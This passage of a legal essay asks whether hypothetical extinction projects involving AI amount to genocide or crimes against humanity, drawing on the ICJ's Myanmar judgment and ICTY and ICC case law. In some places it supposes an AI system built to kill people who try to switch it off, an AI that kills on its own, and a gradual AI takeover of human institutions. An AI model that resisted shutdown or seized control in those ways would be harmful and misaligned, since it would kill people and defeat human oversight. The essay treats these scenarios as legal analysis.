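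Most of these factors describe what the army did, which is normal because few governments announce that they are destroying a people, and a state has no single mind to examine. Myanmar's lawyers had urged the judges not to apply the criminal tribunals' case law automatically, according to Opinio Juris's *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026).

Judges can infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if it is the only conclusion they could reasonably draw. Both sides accepted this "only reasonable inference" test but disagreed about whether Myanmar's conduct had another reasonable explanation. Myanmar said that its forces were fighting terrorism. Philippe Sands, one of The Gambia's lawyers, replied that Myanmar had merely asserted a motive, and that the scale and systematic nature of the campaign went far beyond any military goal (The New York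 Times' *Myanmar* (2026)). The majority accepted that the armed group's attacks had happened, but it found many features of the operations inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency. At paragraph 468, it said it was "fully convinced" of an intent to destroy.

The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what the army did.

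Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, explains that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but it need not be the only intent. Proof that an army wanted to drive people out therefore helps the accused state only if that aim could reasonably account for the evidence without any intent to destroy. Klamberg finds that the majority and dissent agreed on this principle but disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted. He wants courts to test whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation, and then whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

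Attacks on people who were already fleeing illustrate why the judges could disagree. A wish to expel the Rohingya doesn't easily explain shooting at them as they leave, though a wish to punish them might.

Critics disagree about how much the judgment changed. In the first part of his EJIL: Talk! analysis, Milanovic sees "a bit of interpretative loosening" in the definition of intent but no real change, and he finds that the majority kept the strict test of inference. However, he thinks the majority assessed the evidence much more flexibly than the court had in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. To that extent, he agrees with the dissenters that the majority followed the old rules in form but undermined them in practice, though he considers its approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more critical. They argue that the new approach makes genocide hard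 to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and will not necessarily strengthen the Convention.

Both views have merit. The old approach favoured accused states because, as Adnan observes, a government can nearly always offer counter-terrorism, loss of control or mixed motives as another explanation for its conduct. But a court that infers the aim of destruction too readily from destructive conduct would come close to accepting knowledge in place of intent. For Project B, that possibility matters more than the result in Myanmar's case.

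### Project A and direct evidence of purpose

A prosecutor would hardly need these inferences against Project A. Its members have said that they want everyone dead, and they would consider the project a failure if people survived. Their best defence remains that they have not targeted any protected group as such.

If they had written nothing down, the case would be much harder to prove. Suppose police found only a laboratory and several thousand victims of an engineered virus. The defence could suggest extortion, an accident or an attack on one city, and any of these might be a reasonable explanation.

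### Project B, profit and scientific ambition

Project B's leaders have also left written evidence, but much of it helps the defence. It shows that they expected everyone to die but would have chosen the same system if it had left everyone alive. By Duff's test they did not intend the deaths, because they would not have counted humanity's survival as a failure. Under the purpose-based reading, the genocide charge therefore fails before the judges reach the words "as such". A prosecutor at the ICC could cite Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which normally treats knowing that a result is certain as intending it. The defence would reply that the definition of genocide sets its own, stricter rule, and the court's duty to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused would support that reply.

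If the leaders instead expected people to try to switch the system off, and designed it to kill them first, the deaths would be a means to their end. The leaders would then have the rancher's kind of intent, whatever they felt about the deaths. A prosecutor should look at whether the deaths were necessary to the plan or only a foreseen side effect.

If the leaders' own views were unknown, the prosecutor would have to infer them from what the company did, and the defence would offer profit and scientific ambition as rival explanations. Neither motive rules out genocidal intent. The Jelisić appeal judges accepted that a perpetrator with that intent may also want money, and under Klamberg's approach, proving that the company wanted money would not by itself help the defence. The prosecutor's difficulty is that these motives could fully explain the company's conduct, since companies build powerful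 systems, hire researchers and hurry to beat competitors without wanting to destroy anyone.

Profit is a weaker explanation than scientific ambition. A company that expects all its customers, shareholders and directors to die cannot expect to enjoy its earnings for long, so a prosecutor could argue that money does not explain the decision to continue. The defence might answer that the leaders wanted the income for the few years that remained, or did not think the matter through. Scientific ambition is harder to rebut, because someone who mainly wants to have built the system achieves that goal once it works, even if extinction follows.

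To rule out both explanations, a prosecutor would need evidence of conduct that made sense only if the leaders wanted people to die. Removing a safeguard that slowed the system down would not be enough, since a company in a hurry would have another reason to do that. The evidence would be much stronger if the safeguard's only effect was to keep people alive. Even after showing an intent to destroy humanity, the prosecutor would still have to connect that intent to a protected group.

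### What a developer's public statements could prove

Judges use statements as evidence of intent. In the Myanmar case, the ICJ considered hate speech by Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the armed forces, and by a network of military accounts on Facebook. An AI developer's speeches, interviews and posts could also be evidence, but their value would depend on which mental state they revealed.

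Most public warnings from the industry concern risk. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A prosecutor could use it to show that the signatories knew about the danger. But it does not show that they regarded extinction as practically certain, and it is evidence against any claim that they wanted it. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at ten per cent and continues to build is in the same position as the directors whose doctors warned of a one-in-ten epidemic. That is not genocidal intent under either the purpose-based or the knowledge-based reading.

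Project B's written forecasts are different because they record what the leaders expected. If the company had told the public that the danger was small while its leaders told one another that everybody would die, the contrast would help prove that they knew of the danger. It would also make it hard for them to dismiss the private forecasts as idle speculation. But it would not prove intent, because people also conceal dangers for commercial reasons.

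Statements that welcome human extinction are the most useful to a prosecutor, but they are also the easiest to overrate. Sutton's view that succession to AI is inevitable is a prediction, and someone can look forward to an event without acting to cause it. An executive might also exaggerate to attract investors or attention. A statement would be much stronger evidence if it made human extinction a company goal and engineers then made design decisions that advanced that goal. The company's hope of also making money would then matter little, because the prosecutor would have direct evidence of an aim and would not have to rule out every other explanation.

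The same analysis applies to the individual ministers in Project D, since they share the company's expectations and nothing in the facts shows that they want the deaths. In a case against the state, the ICJ would look at official conduct as a whole, and the papers for the national vote could be decisive. The papers would show knowledge if the government asked voters to approve a powerful AI system despite the forecasts, and would be strong evidence of purpose if it asked voters to approve the replacement of humanity. Even then, the government could argue that it had not targeted any protected group as such.

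## Whether replacement without killing can count as destroying a group

Project C, in which a movement persuades or pays people to have no children while AI takes over their institutions, is harder to classify as destroying a group than killing all its members, because everyone lives out a natural life. For genocide, international courts require an intent to destroy a group physically or biologically. A plan to end all births meets that requirement, since a people without children dies out. But genocide also requires one of the five acts listed in the Convention, and an offer that people are free to refuse is probably not one of them. If AI systems took over a nation's institutions while its people went on having children, the nation would not count as destroyed under current case law.

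### Physical, biological and cultural destruction

Lemkin thought a group could be destroyed physically, by killing its members or ruining their health; biologically, by preventing births; or culturally, by removing what made it distinct. The UN Secretariat's 1947 draft of the Convention, which he helped to prepare, followed the same scheme. According to *The Physical, Biological and Cultural Dimensions of Genocide* (Gavira Díaz, 2022), the draft's list of cultural acts included banning a national language, destroying books and monuments, and transferring children to another group. The draft also covered anyone who acted to prevent a group's "preservation or development", a much looser test than destruction.

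The Convention includes neither the looser test nor most of the cultural list. In October 1948 the Sixth Committee voted 25 to 16, with 4 abstentions, to exclude cultural genocide. Delegates later restored only the forcible transfer of children.

The final text does not say what kind of destruction a perpetrator must intend. The ICTY's trial judges had to decide this in 2001 in the case of Radislav Krstić, the corps commander at Srebrenica. They consulted the drafting records and a 1996 commentary by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that helps develop and codify international law. They concluded that the intended destruction must be physical or biological. They knew of arguments for a wider meaning but thought the principle of legality barred them from adopting it. The appeals chamber took the same view in 2004.

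The ICJ followed them. In Bosnia's case against Serbia (2007, paragraph 344), it held that destroying mosques and other heritage is not itself a genocidal act, though it may help to prove an intent to destroy the group physically. In Croatia's case against Serbia (2015, paragraph 136), it held that every act listed in the Genocide Convention, including causing serious mental harm, is genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy the group physically or biologically. The court said that transferring children can meet this requirement because it can affect a group's ability to renew itself.

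Suppose a government bans a minority's language, closes its temples and scatters its families among distant cities, but leaves them alive and free to have children. Two generations later, there may be nobody left who identifies with the minority. Under these rulings the government has not committed genocide, though it may well have committed persecution.

### How the judges reasoned about Srebrenica

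The Srebrenica judgments show how broadly courts can interpret physical destruction. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed between 7,000 and 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys and bused about 25,000 women, children and elderly people out of the enclave. Krstić's lawyers argued that forces who wanted to destroy the community would not have driven most of it to safety.

The trial judges replied that the killers must have known what the loss of two or three generations of men would do to a patriarchal society. The appeals judges added that, with so many men dead, the community would have few children, and that many of the widows could not remarry because their husbands were officially missing. Removing the women and children then ended any remaining chance of the community re-forming in Srebrenica.

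The point about births fits the rule that destruction must be physical or biological, but the point about removal fits less well, because the women and children were alive elsewhere and what had ended was a Muslim community in one place. The appeals judges therefore treated the transfer as evidence of intent, not as a genocidal act in itself. Srebrenica supports the view that preventing a group's future births can destroy it, but there the births were prevented by mass killing.

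### The argument for a wider meaning

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen dissented on this point in the Krstić appeal. He accepted that a perpetrator must commit one of the listed acts, most of which are physical or biological, but he saw no reason why the intended destruction must be too. He argued that what holds a group together is often intangible, and that a perpetrator who destroys those ties has destroyed the group. He denied that he was bringing back cultural genocide. On his view, burning a library would still not be genocide, but killing a people's priests and teachers so that the survivors would give up their identity could be.

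German courts had already accepted a similar view. Nikola Jorgić led a Bosnian Serb paramilitary group near Doboj, in northern Bosnia, and took part in the killing of 22 villagers in 1992. A court in Düsseldorf convicted him of genocide in 1997. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the conviction in 2000, reasoning that the crime protects a group's social existence as well as the lives of its members. Jorgić complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he could not have known the law went so far. That court rejected his complaint in 2007. It acknowledged that many scholars preferred the narrower reading, but found that he could reasonably have foreseen, with legal advice if necessary, that German judges might choose the wider one.

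In 2006, the ICTY trial judges in the case of Momčilo Krajišnik, a Bosnian Serb political leader, also said that a perpetrator could destroy a group by severing the bonds among its members. They nevertheless acquitted him of genocide.

Zsuzsanna Deen-Racsmány, an independent researcher, took a different view in Opinio Juris before the Myanmar judgment, arguing that the ICJ had borrowed a rule of criminal law for disputes where it does not belong. A criminal court must read a definition strictly and ask what the lawmakers meant to punish, which is why the ICTY gave so much weight to the drafting records. Under the law of treaties, judges start from the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. They use the drafting records to confirm that meaning, or to settle it if it is obscure or absurd. The ICJ could therefore in principle give "destroy" a wider meaning than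 a criminal court does.

She finds support in Judge Giorgio Gaja's separate opinion of 2015. He suggested that criminal tribunals can accept a narrow definition of genocide because they can convict the same defendant of other crimes that are easier to prove. The ICJ usually has no such alternative when a state sues under the Genocide Convention.

The obvious objection is that states voted to exclude cultural genocide, so judges should not restore it by reinterpreting the verb "destroy". Shahabuddeen's distinction partly answers this, because the vote removed certain acts from the list but less clearly settled what someone who commits one of the remaining acts must intend. Deen-Racsmány also cites several scholars, including Greenawalt, who think the courts have misread the records.

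The argument is respectable before the ICJ, but the principle of legality makes it weak before the ICC. It has not yet been properly tested, because Myanmar and The Gambia both accepted the narrow rule and the ICJ had no dispute about it to settle. Mexico has rejected the rule in its intervention in South Africa's case against Israel, so the judges have another chance to reconsider it.

A wider meaning of "destroy" would not by itself bring Project C within the definition of genocide, because Shahabuddeen and the German courts still required one of the acts listed in Article II. The two most plausible are inflicting destructive conditions of life, in Article II(c), and imposing measures to prevent births, in Article II(d).

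### Conditions of life and forced displacement

Article II(c) covers slow methods of killing, such as starving a population or denying it medical care. The *Elements of Crimes*, which ICC member states adopted in 2002 to help judges apply the Rome Statute, also mentions systematic expulsion from homes. Nobody needs to have died, but the conditions must be calculated to destroy the group physically.

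The ICJ has applied the requirement of physical destruction strictly. Croatia argued that rape and other sexual violence by Serb forces amounted to destructive conditions of life. Opinio Juris' *Sexual and Reproductive Violence as Genocide in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) explains that the claim failed because the violence was not on a scale that could physically destroy the group.

The Gambia's claim under Article II(c) also failed. A Lowy Institute commentary written before the judgment saw promise in the claim because it did not rely on formal declarations of famine, which a government can prevent by keeping observers out. Instead, the judges would ask whether the authorities had intentionally manipulated the systems that kept the group alive. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports that the judges found too little evidence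 that Myanmar's restrictions on basic goods and services would lead to destructive conditions. This finding does not rule out the approach, which matters for a society whose food and medicine depend on AI systems.

The ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2026) discusses displacement among the factors that point to intent, which also helped The Gambia. Paragraphs 407 to 409 concern the forcible displacement of the Rohingya, and paragraphs 413 to 415 concern the burning and razing of their villages, combined with the organized resettlement of other communities on the land. The judges therefore treated replacing one people with another as evidence of Myanmar's intent, without adding it to the list of genocidal acts.

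This follows the approach of the Srebrenica cases, though the proportions were very different. According to deHahn, the court put the Rohingya killed at 1.2 per cent of those in the country, while many times more fled. When most victims survive in exile, a finding of intent to destroy comes close to treating the break-up of a community as its destruction. This may partly explain the concern about ethnic cleansing that Cohen and Shany raise. Even so, the court's majority began from mass killing, and it did not suggest in its discussion of displacement that replacement alone would have been enough.

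### Measures to prevent births

Article II(d), on "imposing measures" to prevent births, is closer to Project C. The 1947 draft named sterilization, compulsory abortion, segregation of the sexes and obstacles to marriage. Judges in the Akayesu case gave a similar list in 1998 and added that a measure can be psychological, for example when threats or trauma lead people not to have children.

Courts have had few other chances to interpret the provision. *A Legal Analysis of Genocide by "Imposing Measures Intended to Prevent Births"* (2024) noted that nobody had yet been charged with this in an international court. Croatia did raise it against Serbia, but the ICJ found no proof that attackers had committed rapes to prevent births. The Akayesu judges also suggested that forced pregnancy could qualify where a child takes the father's ethnicity. The NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore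 points out that this passage was not necessary to the decision and that no other authority extends the provision so far.

Radhakrishnan and Grey (2026), in *Genocide by Preventing Births*, identify the Myanmar judgment as the first finding by an international court of genocide through measures to prevent births, the act listed in Article II(d). The judges examined restrictions on marriage and births, which in parts of Rakhine State had included a two-child limit for Rohingya couples. In discussing Article II(d) (paragraphs 357 to 372), the court also relied on violence, including, according to deHahn, the killing of infants, some of whom soldiers took from their mothers and threw into a river. Killing infants fits poorly under preventing births, and Article II(a) already covers it, but the finding shows that judges will consider official policy and physical attacks together. O'Brien (2026),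 in *Sexual and Gender-Based Violence in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, welcomes the judgment for looking beyond killing and treating reproductive violence as part of how a group is destroyed.

All these measures came from soldiers or officials whom the Rohingya could not refuse. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on a movement that offers people money.

### What "imposing" means

In its 1996 commentary, on which the Krstić judges relied, the International Law Commission explained that "imposing" requires an element of coercion, so the provision does not cover voluntary birth control programmes that a state sponsors as social policy. The commentary does not bind any court, but its reading matches the ordinary meaning of the word.

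Under the *Elements of Crimes*, the force used in forcibly transferring children need not be physical. It can include fear of violence, psychological oppression, abuse of power and taking advantage of a coercive environment. A prosecutor could argue that imposing measures to prevent births should be read the same way. Project C's movement would clearly be imposing a measure if it evicted couples who had a baby or withheld food from them.

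Payment is harder to classify. An engineer with a good salary who accepts 50,000 dollars to remain childless has made a choice, even if others find it repellent. A family that agrees to sterilization in exchange for grain during a famine has much less choice, particularly if the movement controls the grain. The size of the payment matters less than what happens to those who refuse it. If they can live as before, a court would probably call the programme voluntary.

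A measure can also be imposed through secrecy. In the 1960s and 1970s, Danish doctors fitted thousands of Greenlandic women and girls with contraceptive coils, many without their knowledge or consent. A patient cannot refuse a contraceptive she does not know about, so the absence of threats would not help a defendant. Whether Denmark's programme was genocide is a separate question, which depends on whether anyone intended to destroy the Greenlandic people. Project C would also become an imposed measure if the movement put a contraceptive in drinking water or told patients that permanent sterilization was reversible.

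But suppose the movement forges a study showing that every child born after 2040 will have a painful hereditary disease. Couples read it and decide not to have children. They understand what contraception does, but their reason for using it is false. A prosecutor could argue that a choice based on such a lie is not voluntary. The defence could argue that lying to people is different from imposing a measure on them, and at the ICC the defence's argument would probably be the stronger one.

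Distracting people from having children is even further from coercion. If people spend their evenings with AI companions and never look for a partner, births may fall sharply. But a company that sells the companions for profit has not adopted a measure intended to prevent births. Even if its directors wanted that result, the prosecutor would still need to explain how they had imposed a product that customers can switch off.

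Populations can shrink very quickly without coercion. South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 was about 0.75 children per woman, while a stable population needs roughly 2.1. If that rate continued, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before, and the third generation from now would be less than a twentieth the size of today's. If the definition of genocide included freely chosen childlessness, it would be hard to distinguish a movement like Project C's from ordinary advocacy of smaller families, except by what the advocates ultimately hoped for.

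### The ICC's additional element

At the ICC, a prosecutor would also have to prove an element set out in the *Elements of Crimes*, that the conduct took place in "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group or was capable of destroying the group by itself. Neither the Genocide Convention nor the Rome Statute contains this requirement, but a majority of an ICC chamber applied it in 2009 when considering an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. The majority thought genocide was complete only once the conduct posed a concrete threat to the group's existence. The ICTY's appeals judges had said in the Krstić case that customary law did not require a pattern of similar conduct.

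The element mainly excludes isolated crimes. A doctor who secretly sterilizes ten women from a minority, hoping to end it, could not destroy the group alone and might not be part of a wider pattern. The element would be a small obstacle to a case against Project A or B, since an engineered pathogen or an AI system that kills everyone could destroy any group by itself. A coercive version of Project C might satisfy the element through thousands of similar measures in many clinics. The first few measures could count too, because the *Elements* includes the initial acts of an emerging pattern. But the pattern must be directed against a protected group, so clinics that treat everybody alike would again raise the problem of the words "as such".

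### Project C and gradual disempowerment

As first described, Project C is almost certainly not genocide. Its leaders intend a biological end to humanity, which counts as destruction even in the narrow sense, but they impose nothing and have not singled out a protected group. A version that pressed only Yazidi couples into sterilization, with the aim of ending the Yazidis, would remove both defences.

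A more realistic version might have no leaders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests, and voters and consumers become less able to reverse the change. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. They think the loss of influence could be irreversible and could end in human extinction.

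For most of that process, a prosecutor would have no genocidal act to charge. A ministry that lets AI run its tax office, or an employer that replaces its staff with AI, has not killed anyone or prevented a birth. Even under Shahabuddeen's wider view of destruction, the loss of a people's political and cultural life would not be genocide without one of the listed acts.

The legal position could change late in the process, when people depend on AI-run systems for food, housing and medical care. If the officials in charge then closed a minority's maternity wards, or made its rations conditional on contraception, Article II(d) could apply because they would be using that dependence to impose measures to prevent births. Article II(c) could also apply if cuts to food or medical care were calculated to kill. A genocide conviction would still require a human being who made the decision with the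 aim of destroying that minority. If an AI system cut the supplies and nobody had intended or ordered it, the ICC could not convict anyone of genocide, even if the minority were completely destroyed.

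## Crimes against humanity: extermination and what the accused must know

Crimes against humanity look like a better charge than genocide, because the prosecutor does not have to show that the victims formed a protected group or that anyone aimed to destroy one. Project A easily fits most of the definition. Project B is a harder case because the company's leaders may not have directed an attack against anybody, and because they are guilty only if they were almost certain that people would die.

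The Rwanda tribunal defined extermination more narrowly. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, the judges in the Akayesu case required an attack on national, political, ethnic, racial or religious grounds. At that tribunal, Project A's members could have repeated their answer to the genocide charge, that they had singled nobody out. The Rome Statute has no such requirement for extermination.

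### The attack on a civilian population

Every crime against humanity requires an attack, meaning a course of conduct involving multiple acts of the listed kinds. Under the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, those acts "need not constitute a military attack", so the prosecutor does not have to prove that an army took part or that there was a war.

The attack must be either widespread or systematic. Lawyers usually take "widespread" to mean its scale and "systematic" to mean its organization. The legal philosopher David Luban (2004), in *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity*, argues that a systematic attack can therefore qualify with very few victims, and that "multiple" acts could mean as few as two. He considers it grotesque to argue about how many people must die before they count as a population. On his reading, if Project A's pathogen killed thirty people in one town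 before doctors contained it, the planning behind the release could still make the attack systematic.

The defence might object that a single release is one act, not a course of conduct. ICC judges have described a course of conduct as a series or overall flow of events, rather than a collection of random acts. A release that follows months of preparation and kills people in one country after another probably meets that description. The *Elements* also treats "killed" as interchangeable with "caused death", which supports counting each death as a separate killing.

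The words "any civilian population" include the perpetrators' own compatriots. Luban, following Cherif Bassiouni, a historian of the subject, explains that the Allies needed the category in 1945 because the law of war crimes protected foreign civilians but did not cover Germany's murder of Jews who were its own nationals. A population is still civilian if some soldiers live among it, and soldiers make up well under one per cent of humanity.

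Finally, the accused must know that their conduct is part of the attack, or intend it to be. They do not need to know the details of the plan. An engineer at Project B's company who has read the leaders' forecasts could know enough without knowing when or how people would die, while a colleague who improves the same system's memory but has never heard of the forecasts would lack the required knowledge.

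### Murder, extermination and other inhumane acts

For murder, the prosecutor must prove that the accused killed at least one person as part of the attack. Extermination has one further element, that the killing "constituted, or took place as part of, a mass killing" of civilians. The accused need not have caused all the deaths. Someone who knowingly killed one person at the start of a mass killing could be guilty, because the *Elements* counts the initial conduct as part of the mass killing. The killing may be direct or indirect, including through conditions of life such as starvation.

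Extermination probably covers the destruction of an entire population, although the clause on conditions of life refers to destroying "part of a population". Because the definition of genocide covers destruction "in whole or in part", a defence lawyer could argue that states had left the destruction of a whole population out of extermination. But the clause begins with "including", so it gives one method of extermination without excluding others, and a mass killing has no maximum size. Even where the method is starvation, anyone who destroys a whole population also destroys each part of it.

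Judges who reasoned in this way would not be extending the crime by analogy, because its existing words describe what happened. The opposite reading would lead to the absurd result that a plan to starve nine-tenths of humanity is extermination but a plan to starve everyone is not. The prosecutor could in any case charge murder, whose definition does not mention part of a population.

The word "calculated" is a more serious limit on the clause. Project A's members might destroy the world's grain stores to starve people, and the resulting conditions would plainly be calculated to kill. If Project B's system took over farmland to build data centres, the company's leaders might have foreseen the famine without calculating it. A prosecutor would do better to charge the leaders with causing the deaths indirectly, because that charge does not depend on the word "calculated".

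The category of "other inhumane acts" covers victims who survive. The act must cause great suffering or serious injury to body or health, and must resemble the other listed crimes in nature and gravity. Releasing a pathogen that blinded millions of people could qualify. A prosecutor probably could not rely on general dread of an AI system, because they would have to identify an inhumane act that caused suffering that severe.

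Nobody is killed in Project C, so it cannot be charged as murder or extermination. But Article 7 also lists enforced sterilization, which means permanently depriving a person of the capacity to reproduce without medical justification or "genuine consent". Under the *Elements*, consent obtained by deception is not genuine. If couples read the movement's forged study about a hereditary disease and agree to permanent sterilization at its clinics, the deception could invalidate their consent, whereas under the Genocide Convention it was doubtful that the movement had "imposed" anything. Couples who only stop trying for children have not been sterilized. The crime also excludes birth control without a permanent effect, so putting a temporary contraceptive in the drinking water would need a different charge.

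### Whether releasing a technology is an attack directed against civilians

The legal meaning of "attack" is wider than the everyday one, which would not cover a company releasing a product. The legal meaning depends on the listed acts, and killing can be indirect. A man who opens a tiger's cage beside a school, knowing what the tiger will do, causes the children's deaths although he never touches them. Project B's leaders could argue that their system's decisions were harder to trace to them than the tiger's behaviour is to the man. But if they ran the system expecting it to kill, its independence would be a weak defence, particularly as no other person made the decision.

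The requirement that the attack be "directed against" civilians is harder to meet. The *Elements* refers to a policy that has a civilian population as "the object of the attack". In the 2002 appeal of Dragoljub Kunarac, a Bosnian Serb soldier, the ICTY's judges held that civilians must be the primary object. This requirement distinguishes an assault on a village from a battle in which shells aimed at soldiers also kill villagers.

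A prosecutor could point out that Project B's leaders know the system will kill civilians almost exclusively, and that there are no enemy soldiers or other targets to which those deaths could be incidental. The defence would answer that the deaths are incidental to a business, and that making something dangerous is different from aiming it at people.

Cigarettes kill millions of people every year, and manufacturers can predict this with more confidence than anyone can predict the effects of a new AI system. Yet few lawyers would call selling cigarettes an attack directed against civilians. Smokers buy the product themselves, while most of Project B's victims would have had no dealings with the company, but that difference has more to do with consent than with the target of the company's conduct.

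No international court appears to have ruled on mass deaths that were purely a by-product of a peaceful enterprise. Because judges must read Article 7 strictly, the defence probably has the better argument if the leaders took no step aimed at people. That argument would fail if they had designed the system to kill anyone who tried to switch it off, because civilians would then be its targets, even if the killing served a commercial purpose.

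### Article 30 and virtual certainty

Even if Project B is an attack on civilians, each leader must have had the required state of mind about the deaths. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the man who poisons the reservoir intends the deaths he regards as certain, although he does not want them. The ICC had to decide whether someone who merely accepts a risk of deaths also intends them.

In January 2007, pre-trial judges at the International Criminal Court considered the charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, and held that Article 30 of the Rome Statute included *dolus eventualis* (Badar 2009, *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*). This term from continental European law roughly means foreseeing a result as possible and going ahead regardless. Porro explains in a lecture on Article 30 that under the 2007 decision, awareness of even a low risk could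 satisfy Article 30, provided the person had clearly or expressly accepted that risk.

Another panel rejected that view in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose Congolese troops had entered the Central African Republic in 2002. The International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) settled which charges against him would go to trial. The judges held that Article 30 covers people who want a result and people who do not want it but know it is almost inevitable. It does not cover *dolus eventualis* or recklessness. They called the required standard "virtual certainty", meaning the result will follow unless something unforeseen or unexpected prevents it.

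The judges relied mainly on the wording. States had written that a result "will occur" and could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include possibilities. The drafting history supported this reading, because a paragraph defining recklessness had stayed in the drafts for years until a working group deleted it at the 1998 conference in Rome. The judges also relied on the rule that they must read definitions of crimes strictly.

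The judges therefore found that Bemba lacked the intent to be a joint perpetrator, and sent him to trial only as a commander who had failed to control his troops, a charge with a lower mental standard. He was acquitted on appeal in 2018. The lower standard would be little use against Project B's leaders, because a superior is responsible for crimes that human subordinates commit, and here the AI system does the killing.

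The appeal in Lubanga's case confirmed the Bemba approach. Trial judges had convicted him in 2012 of conscripting and enlisting children under fifteen and using them to fight. They wrote that his plan to build an army had carried a "sufficient risk" of these crimes, and he argued on appeal that this brought back *dolus eventualis*. The International Criminal Court (2014) rejected the argument. Its appeals chamber reasoned that nobody can be absolutely certain about the future, so the standard must be virtual certainty. It found the word "risk" confusing and best avoided, but upheld the conviction because the trial judges had in substance applied the right test.

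The appeals judges also held that a shared plan need not be aimed at committing a crime. Lubanga and his associates wanted an effective army to control the district of Ituri, and carrying out this plan was virtually certain to lead to the recruitment of children. Project B's leaders could therefore not escape liability just because their plan was to build a profitable AI system. The prosecutor would have to show that they knew carrying out the plan was virtually certain to cause mass death.

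### Three leaders: 99, 50 and 10 per cent

Suppose three of the company's leaders approve the launch of the same system. One puts the chance of human extinction at 99 per cent, another at 50 and the third at 10. For now, suppose also that each expects nobody to die if humanity survives.

The leader at 99 per cent probably has the intent that Article 30 requires. The ICC has not put a number on virtual certainty, and the result might depend on where the remaining one per cent comes from. If it is a general allowance for being wrong, the leader is in much the same position as anyone who makes a confident prediction. If it is the chance that a particular shutdown mechanism works, the defence could argue that its success would not be "unforeseen or unexpected". A judge is unlikely to give that argument much weight, because the mechanism's own designer expects it to fail 99 times out of 100.

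The leader who puts the chance at 50 per cent does not have that intent, because someone who thinks a result is as likely as not does not believe that it will occur. The leader who puts it at 10 per cent is even further from the standard. This holds even if both have written that they accept the outcome, because the Bemba judges excluded acceptance of a risk.

Under other standards, all three could be liable. The 2007 Lubanga decision would have covered even the leader at 10 per cent, given a clear written acceptance. The International Criminal Court quotes the ICTY's 2003 trial judgment against Milomir Stakić, which allowed conduct of "minimal risk" to count as intentional killing if the person showed manifest indifference to human life. In Kayishema, the Rwanda tribunal accepted that recklessness or gross negligence was enough for extermination.

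Under the ICC's rule, intent depends on how likely a result is, not on how bad it would be. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Yet under Article 30 a leader who takes that gamble does not intend to kill anyone, while a man who is sure that his poison will kill one neighbour does. The rule is defensible because intent is meant to describe what a person has decided to bring about, but it leaves the most dangerous kind of gamble outside the court's most serious charges.

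The prosecutor may have a way around this, because the required result for extermination is the killing of civilians on a large scale, not extinction. The third leader might expect a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, an 88 per cent chance that the system kills several million people before engineers stop it, and a 2 per cent chance that nobody is hurt. That leader would be 98 per cent sure of a mass killing and could intend extermination while thinking extinction unlikely. A prosecutor should therefore ask what the leaders expected to happen if humanity survived.

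Repeated risks can also add up. If the company commits to launching 44 systems one after another, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.9 to the power of 44). A leader who had done this calculation and approved the whole series, rather than just one launch, would be almost as certain of the outcome as the colleague at 99 per cent.

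All these figures are the leaders' own beliefs. Judges can infer what someone believed from the surrounding facts, but a sincere optimist lacks intent even if every other expert considers disaster certain. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to discourage staff from forecasting. Project B's leaders have already written their forecasts down. If "expect" in those documents means "more likely than not", the charge fails, but if it means "barring a miracle", the mental element is probably satisfied.

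### What "humanity" means in the crime's name

Whether ending the human species is a crime against humanity depends on what "humanity" means. Luban distinguishes two meanings. The word can refer to humanness, the quality of being human, in which case the crime damages something that makes its victims human. It can also refer to humankind, all human beings, in which case the crime wrongs everyone, much as an assault wrongs the community as well as the person who was hit.

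The philosopher Hannah Arendt used the word "humanity" in both senses when she wrote about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In the epilogue to *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, she criticized the Nuremberg Charter for defining crimes against humanity as though they were excesses in pursuit of victory. She thought the new crime was destroying whole peoples under a policy meant to continue in peacetime. She preferred the French prosecutor François de Menthon's phrase, a "crime against the human status". In a later passage that Luban quotes, she explained that genocide attacks human diversity, without which the word "humanity" would have no meaning.

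On this account extinction is a clear case, since it would end human diversity. Some of Arendt's other remarks fit even better. In a 1946 letter to the philosopher Karl Jaspers, reproduced in Public Seminar's *Thought Defying Evil* (2013), she suggested that the Nazis had organized an attempt "to eradicate the concept of a human being". She later associated radical evil with a system in which "all men have become equally superfluous". *Eichmann, Arendt and Freud in Jerusalem* applies those words to perpetrators as well as victims. Project A's members, who would kill themselves along with everyone else so that AI could take over, hold something close to that view of people. But Arendt was describing regimes that destroyed particular peoples, and she did not consider a plan that treated all peoples alike.

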